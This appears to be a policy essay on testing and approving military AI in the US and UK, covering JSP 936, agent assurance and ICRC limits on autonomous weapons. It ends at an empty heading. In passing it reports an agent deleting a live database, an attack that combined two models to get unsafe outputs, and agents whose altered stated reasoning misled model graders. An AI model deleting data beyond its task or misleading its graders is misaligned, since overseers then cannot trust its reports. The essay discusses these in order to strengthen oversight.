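In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen, previously responsible for AI at the National Security Agency, reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards, with no trade-off between them. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, but doubts that people will trust this administration to carry out the parts about responsibility. The memorandum's text supports Nguyen's reading, but it does not say what an official should do when the two requirements conflict,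 for example when a new model is available and its tests are only half finished. The January strategy is clear that the official should then prefer the risk of moving too fast.

### Agent Network

Agent Network applies this approach to a system that can influence attacks. The Department of War announced its launch in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Chief Digital and AI Office leads the programme with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Much of the technology comes from Palantir, whose software underlies the Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, a newer company that coordinates AI agents. The department says the agents can give a commander options within seconds, and that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself.

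The announcement also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but it doesn't specify who will do the testing, what criteria they will use or how poor the results must be to stop a release. Manual 5000.101 can't supply these details because it doesn't yet apply to generative AI, which most current agents run on. Testing throughout fielding is consistent with the case for learning in use, but the promise commits the department to very little unless somebody outside the programme can tell whether a test has failed.

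Agents are also multiplying quickly. Michael told Congress in May that staff had built 100,000 on GenAI.mil. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports that a defence intelligence security official unconnected with Agent Network welcomed the opportunities but thought that governing all the department's agents would be nearly impossible. It also quotes Illia Pashkov, who runs a company and a publication devoted to AI agents. Pashkov has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but also points to a company whose agent wiped a live database.

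### Did evaluation keep up with adoption?

Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon was right to remove old barriers to adopting AI, but that it then failed to build any means of evaluating the systems it let in. Kane is a former government adviser, and Chaudhry works on national security at the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation. They point out that in May 2026 the number of advanced-AI suppliers approved for the most secret networks rose from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators, test facilities or legal staff.

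Two offices might do the evaluating, but both have lost staff. A responsible-AI unit inside the Chief Digital and AI Office began to build clearer test processes in the spring of 2026, then lost people to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had already lost about half its staff, going from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *The D Brief* (2025). (Steckler puts the reduction at nearly 74 per cent of staff and 80 per cent of the budget, perhaps by counting differently.) It has since removed nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team drawn from several offices and a committee to decide who is accountable for AI. By August the deadlines for all three had passed, and none had been set up.

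As a result, the department relies heavily on suppliers' own benchmarks, so it again faces the problem of contractors reporting their best scores. In a 2024 evaluation by an Army corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The software may have improved a great deal since then, but Kane and Chaudhry complain that nobody outside the programme can tell, because the department has no independent means of repeating the comparison.

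Their account of the June memorandum is too harsh in places. The 30-day deployment figure they attribute to it is in the January strategy. They also say the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance, but it does name the officials who must write the common test methods, including the director of the National Security Agency. Their main point still holds, because the memorandum does not specify who must apply those methods to a particular system or provide money for the job.

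Frequent releases also need rules about what to retest, and those rules have gaps too. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced two invented programmes, an AI targeting aid and an ordinary flight planner, through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. The rules supported short release cycles and some AI testing, but gave weak or no guidance on when to retrain a model, how to handle drift or how to trace a model's history. All three are essential for the targeting aid but barely matter for the flight planner. The study examined only documents, so a good programme office may well do better than the rules require.

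Defenders of the strategy can reply that the department had to remove barriers to using AI before it built a large evaluation service. A single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, and until it is granted, a model cannot run on the network where testers would try it on classified data. The department had only 80,000 AI users before GenAI.mil, so officials had little idea which uses would matter or which tests to pay for.

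This is a good reply about security authorisations and access to data, which delay testers as much as anyone. Kane and Chaudhry also want faster, provisional authorisations, but they insist that an authorisation shows only whether software endangers the network, and that somebody must separately test whether it works. The reply also doesn't explain why Hegseth cut the Director's staff in May 2025, eight months before the strategy. A department that planned to remove barriers first and build up evaluation second did not need to start by losing half its most independent evaluators.

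Weak evaluation may slow adoption. A defence official told Steckler that a warship's captain delayed installing an AI update during fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024 because of uncertainty about using it in combat. With a test result the captain trusted, the update might have been installed sooner.

### Where quick release makes sense

Much of the Pentagon's AI use is ordinary office work. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that about 1.5 million people, roughly 43 per cent of its personnel, were using commercial AI tools by June 2026. Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that takes five hours to draft instead of 200. Officials have offered more evidence of time saved than of quality, but a bad draft does little damage if someone reads it before it goes out. Waiting a year for an operational test would do far more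 harm than the test could prevent.

For weapons and targeting, whether to field a system early depends largely on how soon people would notice a fault. Suppose a new system saves two lives a month if it works and loses ten a month if it has a hidden fault, that the chance of such a fault is one in five, and that a six-month test would certainly find it. Fielding the system at once saves an average of 9.6 lives over those six months, before subtracting the lives lost to a fault. If units notice the fault and withdraw the system after a month, the average loss is 2 lives, and fielding early is clearly better. If nobody notices for the whole six months, the average loss is 12, and the army should have waited. There is less reason to wait for a test that might miss the fault, so it matters a great deal whether test ranges can reproduce the conditions of war.

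By this calculation, Ukraine's cheap drones are worth fielding quickly. A pilot sees at once that a drone has lost its signal, and the unit can switch to another model. Steckler warns that the reasoning applies to cheap drones with human pilots but not to fully autonomous systems, whose failures have higher stakes.

A mistaken target recommendation is much harder to catch. The commander may approve it, the strike cannot be undone, and the unit may never learn that it hit the wrong building, in which case the developers get no feedback. Kane and Chaudhry recall that in 2003 American Patriot batteries, working largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The Patriot had been tested for decades, so testing before fielding is no guarantee either. But the crews had learned to trust the system and had no way to question it when its assumptions failed,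 and wider use alone would not have corrected that.

The risk therefore depends more on the use than on the model. The department could give the same language model to report writers within 30 days and to a targeting cell only after separate tests with realistic crews, and still meet its target for the first group. Officials have released at least one system in stages, though apparently for another reason. Michael told Bloomberg (*Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026) that Google's agents began on unclassified networks because most users are there, and that secret networks would follow.

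Uncrewed vehicles and weapons will be the next large test of the approach. Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed their adoption across all the services, with a first working capability by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists milestones for robotics careers, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, but none for testing.

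## The case for assurance by each service under common rules

How soon anyone notices a fault depends on details that a headquarters rarely sees, such as how tired the crew are, what other sensors they can check and how they cope when the software fails. The service that operates a system knows these details best, so some people want each service to hold the assurance case for its own AI and take responsibility for the risk. The defence ministry would write common rules and decide only the hardest cases.

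Suppose the Royal Navy and the Army both buy software that spots small boats in camera images. On a frigate, a lookout and a radar operator are watching the same water, so a boat the software misses may do no harm. On a drone over a river crossing at night, the software may be the only means of spotting boats. A central laboratory could measure how many boats the software misses in each setting, but only the two services could say what a miss would lead to, and so how many misses they can accept.

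Supporters also argue that responsibility keeps commanders alert. An officer who has personally accepted the risk has a reason to ask what the evidence covers and to withdraw the system when conditions change, while one who receives a certificate from a distant office can assume that no further checking is needed.

### The British rules

Britain's JSP 936 comes close to this arrangement. Its public part, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to all the ministry's staff and to every stage of a system's life. It covers object recognition, planning aids, language models and reinforcement learning, a wider scope than that of the Pentagon's Manual 5000.101. It excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for good practice. The ministry admits that much of the policy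 is an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist when it came out.

Every project has to follow five principles:

- **Human-centricity:** the team assesses the system's good and bad effects on everyone it touches, including civilians and the targets of military action.
- **Responsibility:** named people answer for its outcomes and keep control of it.
- **Understanding:** the people who work with it understand it well enough for their own role.
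- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those in charge look for unintended harms and reduce them.
- **Reliability:** the team can demonstrate that it is reliable, robust and secure.

The Ministry of Defence applies these principles through levels of approval rather than a list of permitted and forbidden systems. It holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, and that a team can probably deliver almost any concept responsibly if it designs in enough human control. The team rates the ethical risk of each use by judging likelihood and impact together, and the rating determines who has to approve it.

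| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The defence organisation that owns the project, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |
| Major | A body for the whole of defence, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee |
| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, a senior civil servant at the ministry, or ministers by exception |

A project can reach ministers this way even if it is too cheap to reach them on cost alone. Teams working on AI that helps to apply physical force, or on AI in novel or contentious roles, must refer the project to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team, if its ethical risk is high enough to need an owner at the top of the department. Read literally, the rules send a system to a minister if its rating is high, not just because it is a weapon.

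The rating counts only residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and work as intended. This is ordinary practice in risk management, but it can give a dangerous system a low rating. For example, a targeting aid might be a severe risk by itself but a moderate one if an officer reliably catches its mistakes. A service could approve that aid without going to the ministry, on the assumption that its officers will catch the mistakes. That assumption needs testing more than anything else about the aid, but the first rating comes at the start of the project, before anyone can have tested it.

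### A route-planning aid, from proposal to review

A hypothetical example shows how the rules work for a medium-risk system. The Army wants a tool that plans routes for supply convoys. The tool uses maps, bridge limits and reports of blocked roads to propose three routes, and a transport officer picks one.

The team begins by identifying the Army's Responsible AI Senior Officer and the people the aid could affect, including the drivers and the civilians along the road. It then considers what could go wrong, such as a bad route putting a 30-tonne truck on a bridge built for 20 tonnes. As safeguards, the team plans to have ordinary software reject any route that breaks a bridge limit and the transport officer check the rest. With both safeguards working, the team rates the remaining risk as moderate, so the Army can approve the aid itself. The official in charge of the project must also tell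 the Responsible AI Senior Officer about it, as the policy requires for "medium or high risk" projects. The policy does not match those terms to its five ratings, though moderate presumably counts as medium.

Next, the team sets a performance target and defines the operating envelope as paved roads in northern Europe, vehicles of up to 40 tonnes and maps less than a week old. Where AI replaces human work, the Ministry of Defence allows a team to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. Suppose long experience shows that human planners choose a seriously faulty route 2 per cent of the time. The aid makes 4 serious errors on 300 past journeys, or 1.3 per cent, which looks better than the human rate. But with so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4 and 3.4 per cent. If the aid made 40 errors on 3,000 journeys, the range would narrow to about 1 to 1.8 per cent,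 and the team could fairly claim that the aid is no worse than people. JSP 936 requires the team's confidence to match the risk of failure but gives no figure, so somebody in the Army has to decide whether 300 journeys are enough.

A separate verification team then tests the aid on journeys the developers have not used. The tests must cover the whole envelope, including its edges, such as a 40-tonne truck at a bridge with a 40-tonne limit. They must also show that the aid behaves safely outside the envelope. For example, it could decline an officer's request for a route through a country for which it has no maps, and hand the job back. Transport officers must also take part in the testing. If the developers ran the aid on office computers and units will run it on laptops in vehicles, the team must work out what difference that makes.

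The aid's records must include its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses, the source of its data and the conditions it is approved for. An Army official with delegated authority reads the evidence and decides whether to approve the aid. The Ministry of Defence forbids adopting AI when the evidence leaves too much uncertainty for the risk involved.

Once units are using the aid, the Army must monitor its performance and its surroundings "at an appropriate rate". If a brigade takes it to Norway in January and finds ice on the roads, it is using the aid outside the approved envelope. When the supplier retrains the aid, testers must check the new behaviour and repeat the old tests, in case the aid has got worse at something it used to do well. If the aid begins to behave outside acceptable bounds, the Army must stop using it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

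The aid's use may also change. Units might begin using it to plan ammunition runs while enemy drones are hunting the trucks. A mistake would then kill more people, and the officer would have less time to catch it. A material change in scope calls for a new risk assessment, which might produce a rating of major and send the aid to a defence-wide committee. *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a similar change in an invented case. Without anyone acting in bad faith, a tool bought to sort sensor data gradually moves closer to live missions, until its output helps someone decide where to send a drone. The tiered approvals only work if somebody notices this kind of change and reports it.

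The Army's executive board must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The statement covers the Army's AI as a whole, and JSP 936 does not require anyone at the ministry to look at the route-planning aid in particular.

### What the organisations have done so far

By September 2024 the Ministry of Defence had appointed 18 Responsible AI Senior Officers, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024). They were still working out how to fit the task into their existing governance and how to staff it. A year later the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarised the statements their organisations had produced. It lists 17 organisations with a senior officer, including the Army, the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force, the procurement organisation, the ministry's police and a steelmaker.

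The officers make sure that their organisation has people and procedures for developing, testing and certifying systems, rather than doing this work themselves. They also make sure that it has a way to pass serious risks upwards. In some organisations, technical experts support the senior officer on top of their normal jobs.

More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. A few had set up AI centres as a single point of entry for projects, and several used groups around their chief technology officer. Some had adapted the ministry's central assurance framework to their own work. A minority said they were not yet using AI, and the ministry calls the whole effort "formative".

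The report is much less useful for comparing the three services. It quotes the Army once, on the need for careful planning without too much bureaucracy, and mentions the Royal Navy and the Royal Air Force only in the list. It doesn't say how many systems received each rating, how many went up to the ministry, or how many were rejected or withdrawn. It therefore shows that organisations are building the structure, but not whether it stops bad systems. The Ministry of Defence promises to implement the report's recommendations, but the published text doesn't list them.

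The Defence AI Centre wrote the AI Practitioner's Handbook to give project teams more practical help with meeting JSP 936. Whittaker, a lawyer who summarised the handbook in *AI and Defence*, says it asks for a system card as well as a model card. In the convoy example, the system card would describe everything around the model, such as the software that checks bridge limits and the maps it relies on. A process map shows which evidence each stage needs and when a developer should take a problem to the project's owner or the senior officer. Under the handbook, teams repeat the assurance cycle for as long as the system is in use. The handbook's legal and ethical material was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

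### Shared ranges and shared data

Few services could afford to build everything they need to test their own systems. The Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* sets out a plan for military equipment in general, called Future Advantage Through Evaluation. Under the plan, testers would collect evidence from simulations, test ranges, exercises and operations throughout a system's life, rather than treating testing as something equipment passes once. They would store the evidence where others can find and reuse it.

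The ministry wants the change because satellites can now observe live tests, and realistic trials of many connected systems cost too much to run routinely. Some software may also need updates within minutes or hours, far faster than the present approach can support. The ministry's head office, its scientists and its procurement organisation would invest in shared facilities, while the commands of the three services would often lead in developing new test methods. An Army team could then design its own trial of the convoy aid and run it on a simulation network that somebody else maintains.

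The plan contains little about AI and doesn't specify who approves anything. It is also less firm than a strategy: the Ministry of Defence web page that introduces it, *Defence Test and Evaluation* (2024), calls it a foundation for consultation and makes every initiative in it subject to approval. The page dates the plan to September 2024, with an update on 30 January 2026. A ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* gives the early 2030s as the target for the shared facilities, with funding that depends on a separate investment plan.

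### Other ways to divide the work

JSP 936 creates no equivalent of the American Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an official outside the services who approves major test plans. A British system with a moderate rating can go from proposal to use without anyone outside its organisation approving the test plan or the result.

British intelligence agencies keep even more of the work in-house. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 15 interviews with officials and companies, describes Bailo, a tool built by the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Bailo stores a card for each model and puts the model through a technical review and a policy review. Staff do most of the testing and use outside tools only for specialised tasks. One official thought assurance was "generally done well" in national security. The official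 was judging colleagues, but the agencies did start early and hire people with the right skills. By contrast, interviewees described AI assurance in defence as "nascent" and "not mature", though they saw "pockets of excellence" in testing more generally.

Australia uses test results much as Britain does. Under the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Test and Evaluation Strategy* (2021), the managers of each military capability use tests to make decisions about risk, from the first concept until disposal. The strategy covers all kinds of equipment, so managers would need other guidance on questions such as how often to test a model that its supplier keeps retraining.

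NATO may add its own standard to those of the national ministries. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI when JSP 936 came out, and the Ministry of Defence planned to use the results in later versions of its policy. A common certificate could save allies from examining the same software separately, but each country would still have to decide whether its own crews can use it safely. For now, the ministry requires the British senior officer to be satisfied that any foreign AI meets British policy.

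### Can a service judge itself?

Critics say the ladder encourages optimism, because the Army wants the convoy aid and also rates its risk, tests it, approves it and reports on it. GAO's auditors have found for decades that people close to American weapon programmes expect too much of them, and there is no obvious reason to think British officers are different. Under the ladder, that optimism could also lead the Army to rate the risk too low, which would keep the project away from the people most likely to question it.

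Supporters reply that a service suffers the consequences of its own mistakes. If the aid sends trucks onto weak bridges, Army drivers die and Army officers have to explain why. This is a good reason to trust a service with risks to its own people. The argument is weaker when the harm falls on others, such as civilians in a village that the convoys now pass through, or an allied unit that receives the wrong supplies. Teams have to identify these groups and assess the effects on them, but nobody who approves a moderate system represents them.

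JSP 936 provides for some internal independence. It recommends, but doesn't require, that large projects and those with significant ethical risk have an ethics manager and an independent assurance mechanism. An existing safety or quality manager in the same organisation can take the ethics manager's role if they are competent and independent enough. The ministry also has an ethics panel that includes outside critics. The panel advises on policy and has reviewed case studies, but it doesn't approve systems.

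Pressure to move fast will make low ratings more attractive. In the Ministry of Defence's open letter *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (10 June 2026), the defence secretary and the heads of the armed forces and the ministry told staff to be bold and promised frontier models "as soon as possible across all classifications". They also set up a taskforce to bring AI quickly into intelligence, planning and swarms of uncrewed vehicles. Each part of defence must write its own plan for adopting AI. A project officer who has to carry out such a plan will know that the service can decide on a project itself if the rating is moderate, but that a major rating sends it to a committee.

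Having someone outside the service set the rating, or at least check it, would answer much of this objection. The service would still handle everything below that level. The outsider would need to read the risk assessment and ask for evidence about the safeguards, which takes far less time than a full test.

### Will standards drift apart?

If 17 organisations apply the same rules, each may set a different standard, because many of the duties in JSP 936 depend on words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate". The Army might check the convoy aid every week and the Royal Air Force might check an identical one every quarter, and both could claim to comply. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a June 2026 review by Cockburn and Farrow, who identified eight areas in which the policy is hard to put into practice, including managing evidence and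 how people and AI work together. They concluded that the policy gives defence a foundation but needs better methods and guidance. An interviewee told Karner and colleagues that JSP 936 had helped to anchor discussions in the ministry and the Army, but other interviewees wanted more detail.

Defenders of the model answer that it is meant to allow some variation. The frigate and the river crossing need different limits on missed boats, because a uniform limit would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. That justifies different thresholds and envelopes, but the services still need to mean the same thing by "moderate", since that rating determines whether anyone outside the service sees the case. The ministry could find out how far the meanings have diverged by giving several organisations the same project file and comparing their ratings. Outsiders cannot easily try this because the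 method for rating risk is in a separate toolkit that does not appear to be public.

Suppliers are another source of variation. A minister's written answer to Parliament (Pollard, 2025, *Defence*) confirms that AI bought from outside must meet the same standards as AI developed within the ministry. To hold a company to those standards, a service needs a contract that gives it evidence that the company meets them. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that the monitoring requirement in JSP 936 has not yet led to concrete contract terms, and the senior officers reported a pressing need for more consistent terms. A small organisation negotiating alone with a large AI company will probably get less access than the ministry could get for everyone.

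### Who will do the testing?

The most practical objection is that Britain doesn't have enough experts. In their statements to the Ministry of Defence, all the organisations named the supply of qualified people as a problem, and the ministry called it the most significant challenge they had identified. Dividing the few specialists among 17 organisations could leave some with nobody who can tell a good test from a bad one. The ministry also warned of duplicated work where an organisation lacks the maturity to be an intelligent customer.

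Karner and colleagues compare several remedies. A central laboratory could keep specialists together and do most of the testing for everyone, but it would become a bottleneck if demand exceeded its capacity, and it might miss faults that appear only when a model is integrated into a larger system. Private testers are available immediately and cover the cost of training their own staff. But buyers have no certification scheme for identifying the competent ones, and a service that always hires outsiders doesn't learn to do the testing itself. One official hoped for a mix in which the government sets the criteria, contractors gather evidence that they have met them, and the government validates the result using its own testers or another company's.

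Parts of such a mixture already exist. The Defence AI Centre's AI Model Arena went live in March 2026. It is a shared platform where suppliers test their models against defence tasks. In the June letter, the Ministry of Defence promised to explore with the government's AI Security Institute how to quickly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task".

The case for assurance by each service still holds if the services share testers, because the people who run a test need not be the people who accept the risk. A central team could measure the convoy aid's error rate on 3,000 journeys more cheaply and probably better than the Army could. The Army would still have to find out whether a transport officer at the end of a night shift notices when all three routes are bad.

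## The case for approving only narrow uses, or banning unpredictable weapons

The Army could state the convoy aid's operating envelope in one sentence. That is much harder for an agent that picks its own sources, or for a swarm searching for targets over a city. One response is for authorities to approve only the uses their evidence covers, even if others might be useful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants governments to go further and prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot predict.

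A narrow approval can be widened as evidence improves, and a senior officer can knowingly accept some of the remaining uncertainty. A prohibition would take that choice away, even from an officer with an urgent need and no other weapon.

### Assumptions that agents undermine

Much of the argument for narrow approvals comes from Richard and colleagues' study of AI agents for command and control, the work of directing forces. They conclude that publicly documented test methods cannot support broad claims about how such a system will behave. An authority that insists on evidence can therefore approve only narrow uses. Richard and colleagues don't propose a rule against wider approvals, and they leave the fielding authority to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable.

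The researchers screened 26 documents on testing and certifying AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices. They counted a practice only if the document showed what testers examine, at what stage of the system's life and against what criterion. For each method, they asked what must be true of a system for its test results to apply in the field. They also held about a dozen interviews with people who work on operational testing, defence purchasing, evaluation of advanced AI and military AI policy. They identified eight such assumptions, in four groups.

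| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent may break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes, so one example can stand for many | It puts together new actions as it works |
| | They can list the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult |
| | The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | Users can add tools and other agents after approval |
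| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step depends on the last, and memory can carry over |
| | Evidence holds until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without any declared change |
| | The objective stays the same | It reorders its priorities as the situation develops |
| Composability | A part behaves in the whole system much as it did alone | Its inputs now come from other agents |
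| Supervisability | A person has the knowledge, authority and time to step in | It may work too fast, or too obscurely, to follow |

A hypothetical agent that recommends how to allocate forces illustrates the problem with specifiability. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the main attack's screening unit an hour before the attack begins, which would leave the attackers exposed. A tester who sorts recommendations by type would file both under "reassign a unit" and might examine only the harmless one.

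Failures of stability are harder to notice. The agent that updates a naval task group's picture of the sea passes both observations and its own inferences from one watch to the next, without marking which is which. If it guessed on Monday that a radar contact was a fishing boat, the officer on duty on Thursday may mistake the guess for a sighting. Nothing prompts a re-test, because nobody has changed the software.

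The example for composability is a planning system that hands supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three separate agents. Each returns a sensible plan, but the plans assume that the same forces will be in different places. No test of one agent alone could reveal the conflict. A system may also be insecure even when each of its parts is secure. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker got unsafe outputs from each of two models less than 3 per cent of the time when using them separately, but 43 per cent of the time when combining them.

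How well an officer can supervise the force-allocation agent depends on how fast the officer has to work. If the agent produces recommendations all day, its speed determines how many the officer must check, and the officer has the least time for each when the fighting is heaviest. A 99 per cent approval rate might mean that the agent is excellent or that the officer has stopped reading its recommendations. Richard and colleagues therefore want records of when and why officers reject recommendations.

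### Narrower claims, and evidence that expires

They derive ten narrower claims that test teams might be able to support as methods mature. Three deal with specifiability: that an agent is trustworthy in one stated role and context, that evaluators can recognise when an agent has used a bad method to reach a good-looking answer, and that software checks the most dangerous actions against written rules before they take effect. For example, an authority might approve the force-allocation agent to draft moves within one brigade, with software blocking any order to a unit already committed to an attack unless a named officer has authorised it.

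Checking the steps an agent takes is laborious, so developers often ask another language model to grade them. Richard and colleagues advise against certifying a system on such grades. They cite work in which changing an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, raised the grader's rate of false positives by up to 90 per cent.

Three more claims concern stability: that testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, that they can find its cause, and that operators can correct a mistake quickly enough for the mission. Correction is difficult because a false sighting of a fishing boat may have spread to summaries, plans and other agents' memories before anyone deletes it.

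The last four claims apply to teams of agents. Testers would have to measure the whole team again, examine the messages between its members, trace failures to their source and detect abilities or goals that appear only in combination. The evidence here looks especially weak. Seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the variation between runs.

Richard and colleagues make no claims about supervisability, because testing it requires experiments with human operators, which their review did not cover. This omission is serious because many public assurances about military agents rely on a human being in charge.

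To handle the remaining uncertainty, they propose that test evidence should expire under stated conditions and that someone should be responsible for the risk. They draw on practice in fields such as civil aviation, nuclear power and medicine. American regulators, for instance, let the maker of a medical device agree with them in advance on a limited range of later changes.

Suppose a general approves the planning system for one headquarters. The approval lapses after 60 days, or earlier if the supplier changes the model, someone connects a new source of data, or the system starts to behave differently from a frozen copy of the approved version. Staff can check for differences by giving both versions the same sample of live inputs. When the approval lapses, the general has to order new tests, narrow the approval or return to the frozen copy. The British rules require the Army to stop using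 a system once its behaviour becomes unacceptable, whereas an expiry date would require it to stop unless somebody showed that the behaviour was still acceptable. Without a named owner, an expired approval can continue because nobody is responsible for ending it.

The 60-day figure is invented, and nobody has a well-founded one to replace it. Richard and colleagues say the main unresolved issue is how much change should prompt new tests, a rollback or withdrawal. Too long an expiry period gives false comfort, but shortening it too much would take up all the time of the few testers available.

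The study is also limited by its reliance on public documents. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and experienced testers may do more than their manuals describe. The study included no experiments on military agents, and many of the remedies it discusses come from recent preprints and haven't been validated in command and control. It gives good reasons to doubt that test results will hold in the field, but it can't show how often they don't.

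### Would narrow approvals survive a war?

An enemy has good reason to push a system outside its operating envelope. Makers of self-driving cars can list the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, and Richard and colleagues suggest that military testers adapt this method. They concede that it transfers poorly, because commanders face opponents who create conditions that nobody listed. Narrow limits can also remove the feature that made a system worth buying. The naval agent would be much easier to test with its memory frozen, but it could not then pass an up-to-date picture to the next watch.

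Units may also ignore limits that get in their way. If an approval covers exercises but not operations, staff who have planned every exercise with the system will want to use it in operations too. They may then do so without telling anyone, so testers never learn how it performed. If units routinely break a narrow approval, it could be less safe than a wider one they would follow.

Supporters can reply that approvals may limit what a system does rather than where units use it. An approval could let the naval agent read any source but require an officer's consent before the agent retasks a ship's radar. If software enforces the limit, it does not depend on a tired crew remembering it. Authorities can also begin with a narrow use and widen it as evidence comes in, which gives units a reason to report problems.

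These replies work well for actions that software can recognise, such as sending an order, but less well for a bad plan that an officer then approves. Enforcement can also be dangerous, because a system that locks itself when a brigade crosses a border may do so during a battle. An override that records who used it, and why, would let a commander accept the risk openly. But if commanders used it every day, the approval would no longer limit how the system is used.

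### The Red Cross position

The ICRC proposes to restrict autonomous weapons, which it defines much as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) excludes tools that only advise a human, so Agent Network would fall outside the proposal as long as people choose the targets. The ICRC's definition covers mines, which need no AI, because whoever steps on or drives over one sets it off.

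The argument starts from existing law, which prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A user cannot direct such weapons at a specific military objective, or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The ICRC concludes that the user must therefore judge, when activating the weapon, whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. The user can't do this without being able to predict what will trigger a strike. Using a weapon whose behaviour its user cannot understand, predict or explain is, in the paper's words, "tantamount to blind firing".

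The ICRC has recommended a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons since May 2021. It also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, partly for ethical reasons and partly because a person's legal status can change in seconds. A soldier who was a lawful target when the weapon took off may be wounded or surrendering when it arrives. Testers could not collect images of every way people surrender.

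The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons under strict conditions:

- they attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships or military radars, and not a civilian lorry that soldiers happen to be using;
- users limit how long they operate, over what area and how many times they can strike;
- no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- a human can supervise them and switch them off in time, as far as this is feasible, and where it is not, they destroy or disable themselves.

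Most present uses come close to these conditions. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships, and human operators supervise almost all of these weapons. The treaty would therefore require few changes to current practice. The ICRC is concerned that armed forces are extending autonomy to swarms and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they detect a target), and using it against a wider range of targets.

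The ban's reach into machine learning is less clear. The legal argument is most convincing for weapons that keep learning after launch, and for swarms whose joint behaviour nobody designed. But the paper also lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" among those likely to be unpredictable, without specifying whether the learning has to continue in use. In October 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General gave control by machine-learning algorithms as an example of what states should prohibit, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The distinction matters for testing because testers can run a frozen recogniser of radar vehicles on thousands of images and expect the fielded copy to be the same software, which they can't expect of one that keeps learning in flight.

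### Legal reviews under Article 36

Governments already have a procedure for keeping unlawful weapons out of service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when they study, develop, acquire or adopt the weapon. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews. The ICRC considers such reviews critical for every state, including those that haven't joined the protocol.

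The reviewer judges a weapon in its normal or expected circumstances of use, and so needs test data from those circumstances. For a munition that hunts mobile radars, the lawyer would want to know:

- which signals make it attack, and whether anything civilian gives off similar ones;
- how often it picks the wrong object in the terrain and weather where units will use it;
- how accurately it hits the object it has picked;
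- what it does when an enemy jams or deceives it.

An average score doesn't show which mistakes a weapon makes. Suppose a munition misidentifies one vehicle in a hundred. The legal position is much worse if nearly all of the misidentified vehicles are ambulances than if they are enemy tanks. Testers therefore have to report what the software confuses with what, as well as how often.

A state must also carry out a new review if a modification alters the weapon's function or effects. The ICRC applies this rule to machine learning that changes how a weapon selects or attacks its targets, so the law in effect requires re-testing after such a change. If a supplier sent out a new recogniser every month, the state might have to carry out a review every month. A weapon that kept learning how to select targets during a mission would need a new review before the mission ended, which is impossible.

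The ICRC says that rigorous reviews should already keep unacceptable weapons out of service and impose many of the limits it wants. It still thinks a treaty is necessary because governments disagree about what existing law requires. Careful lawyers in different countries could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test report.

### How predictable is predictable enough?

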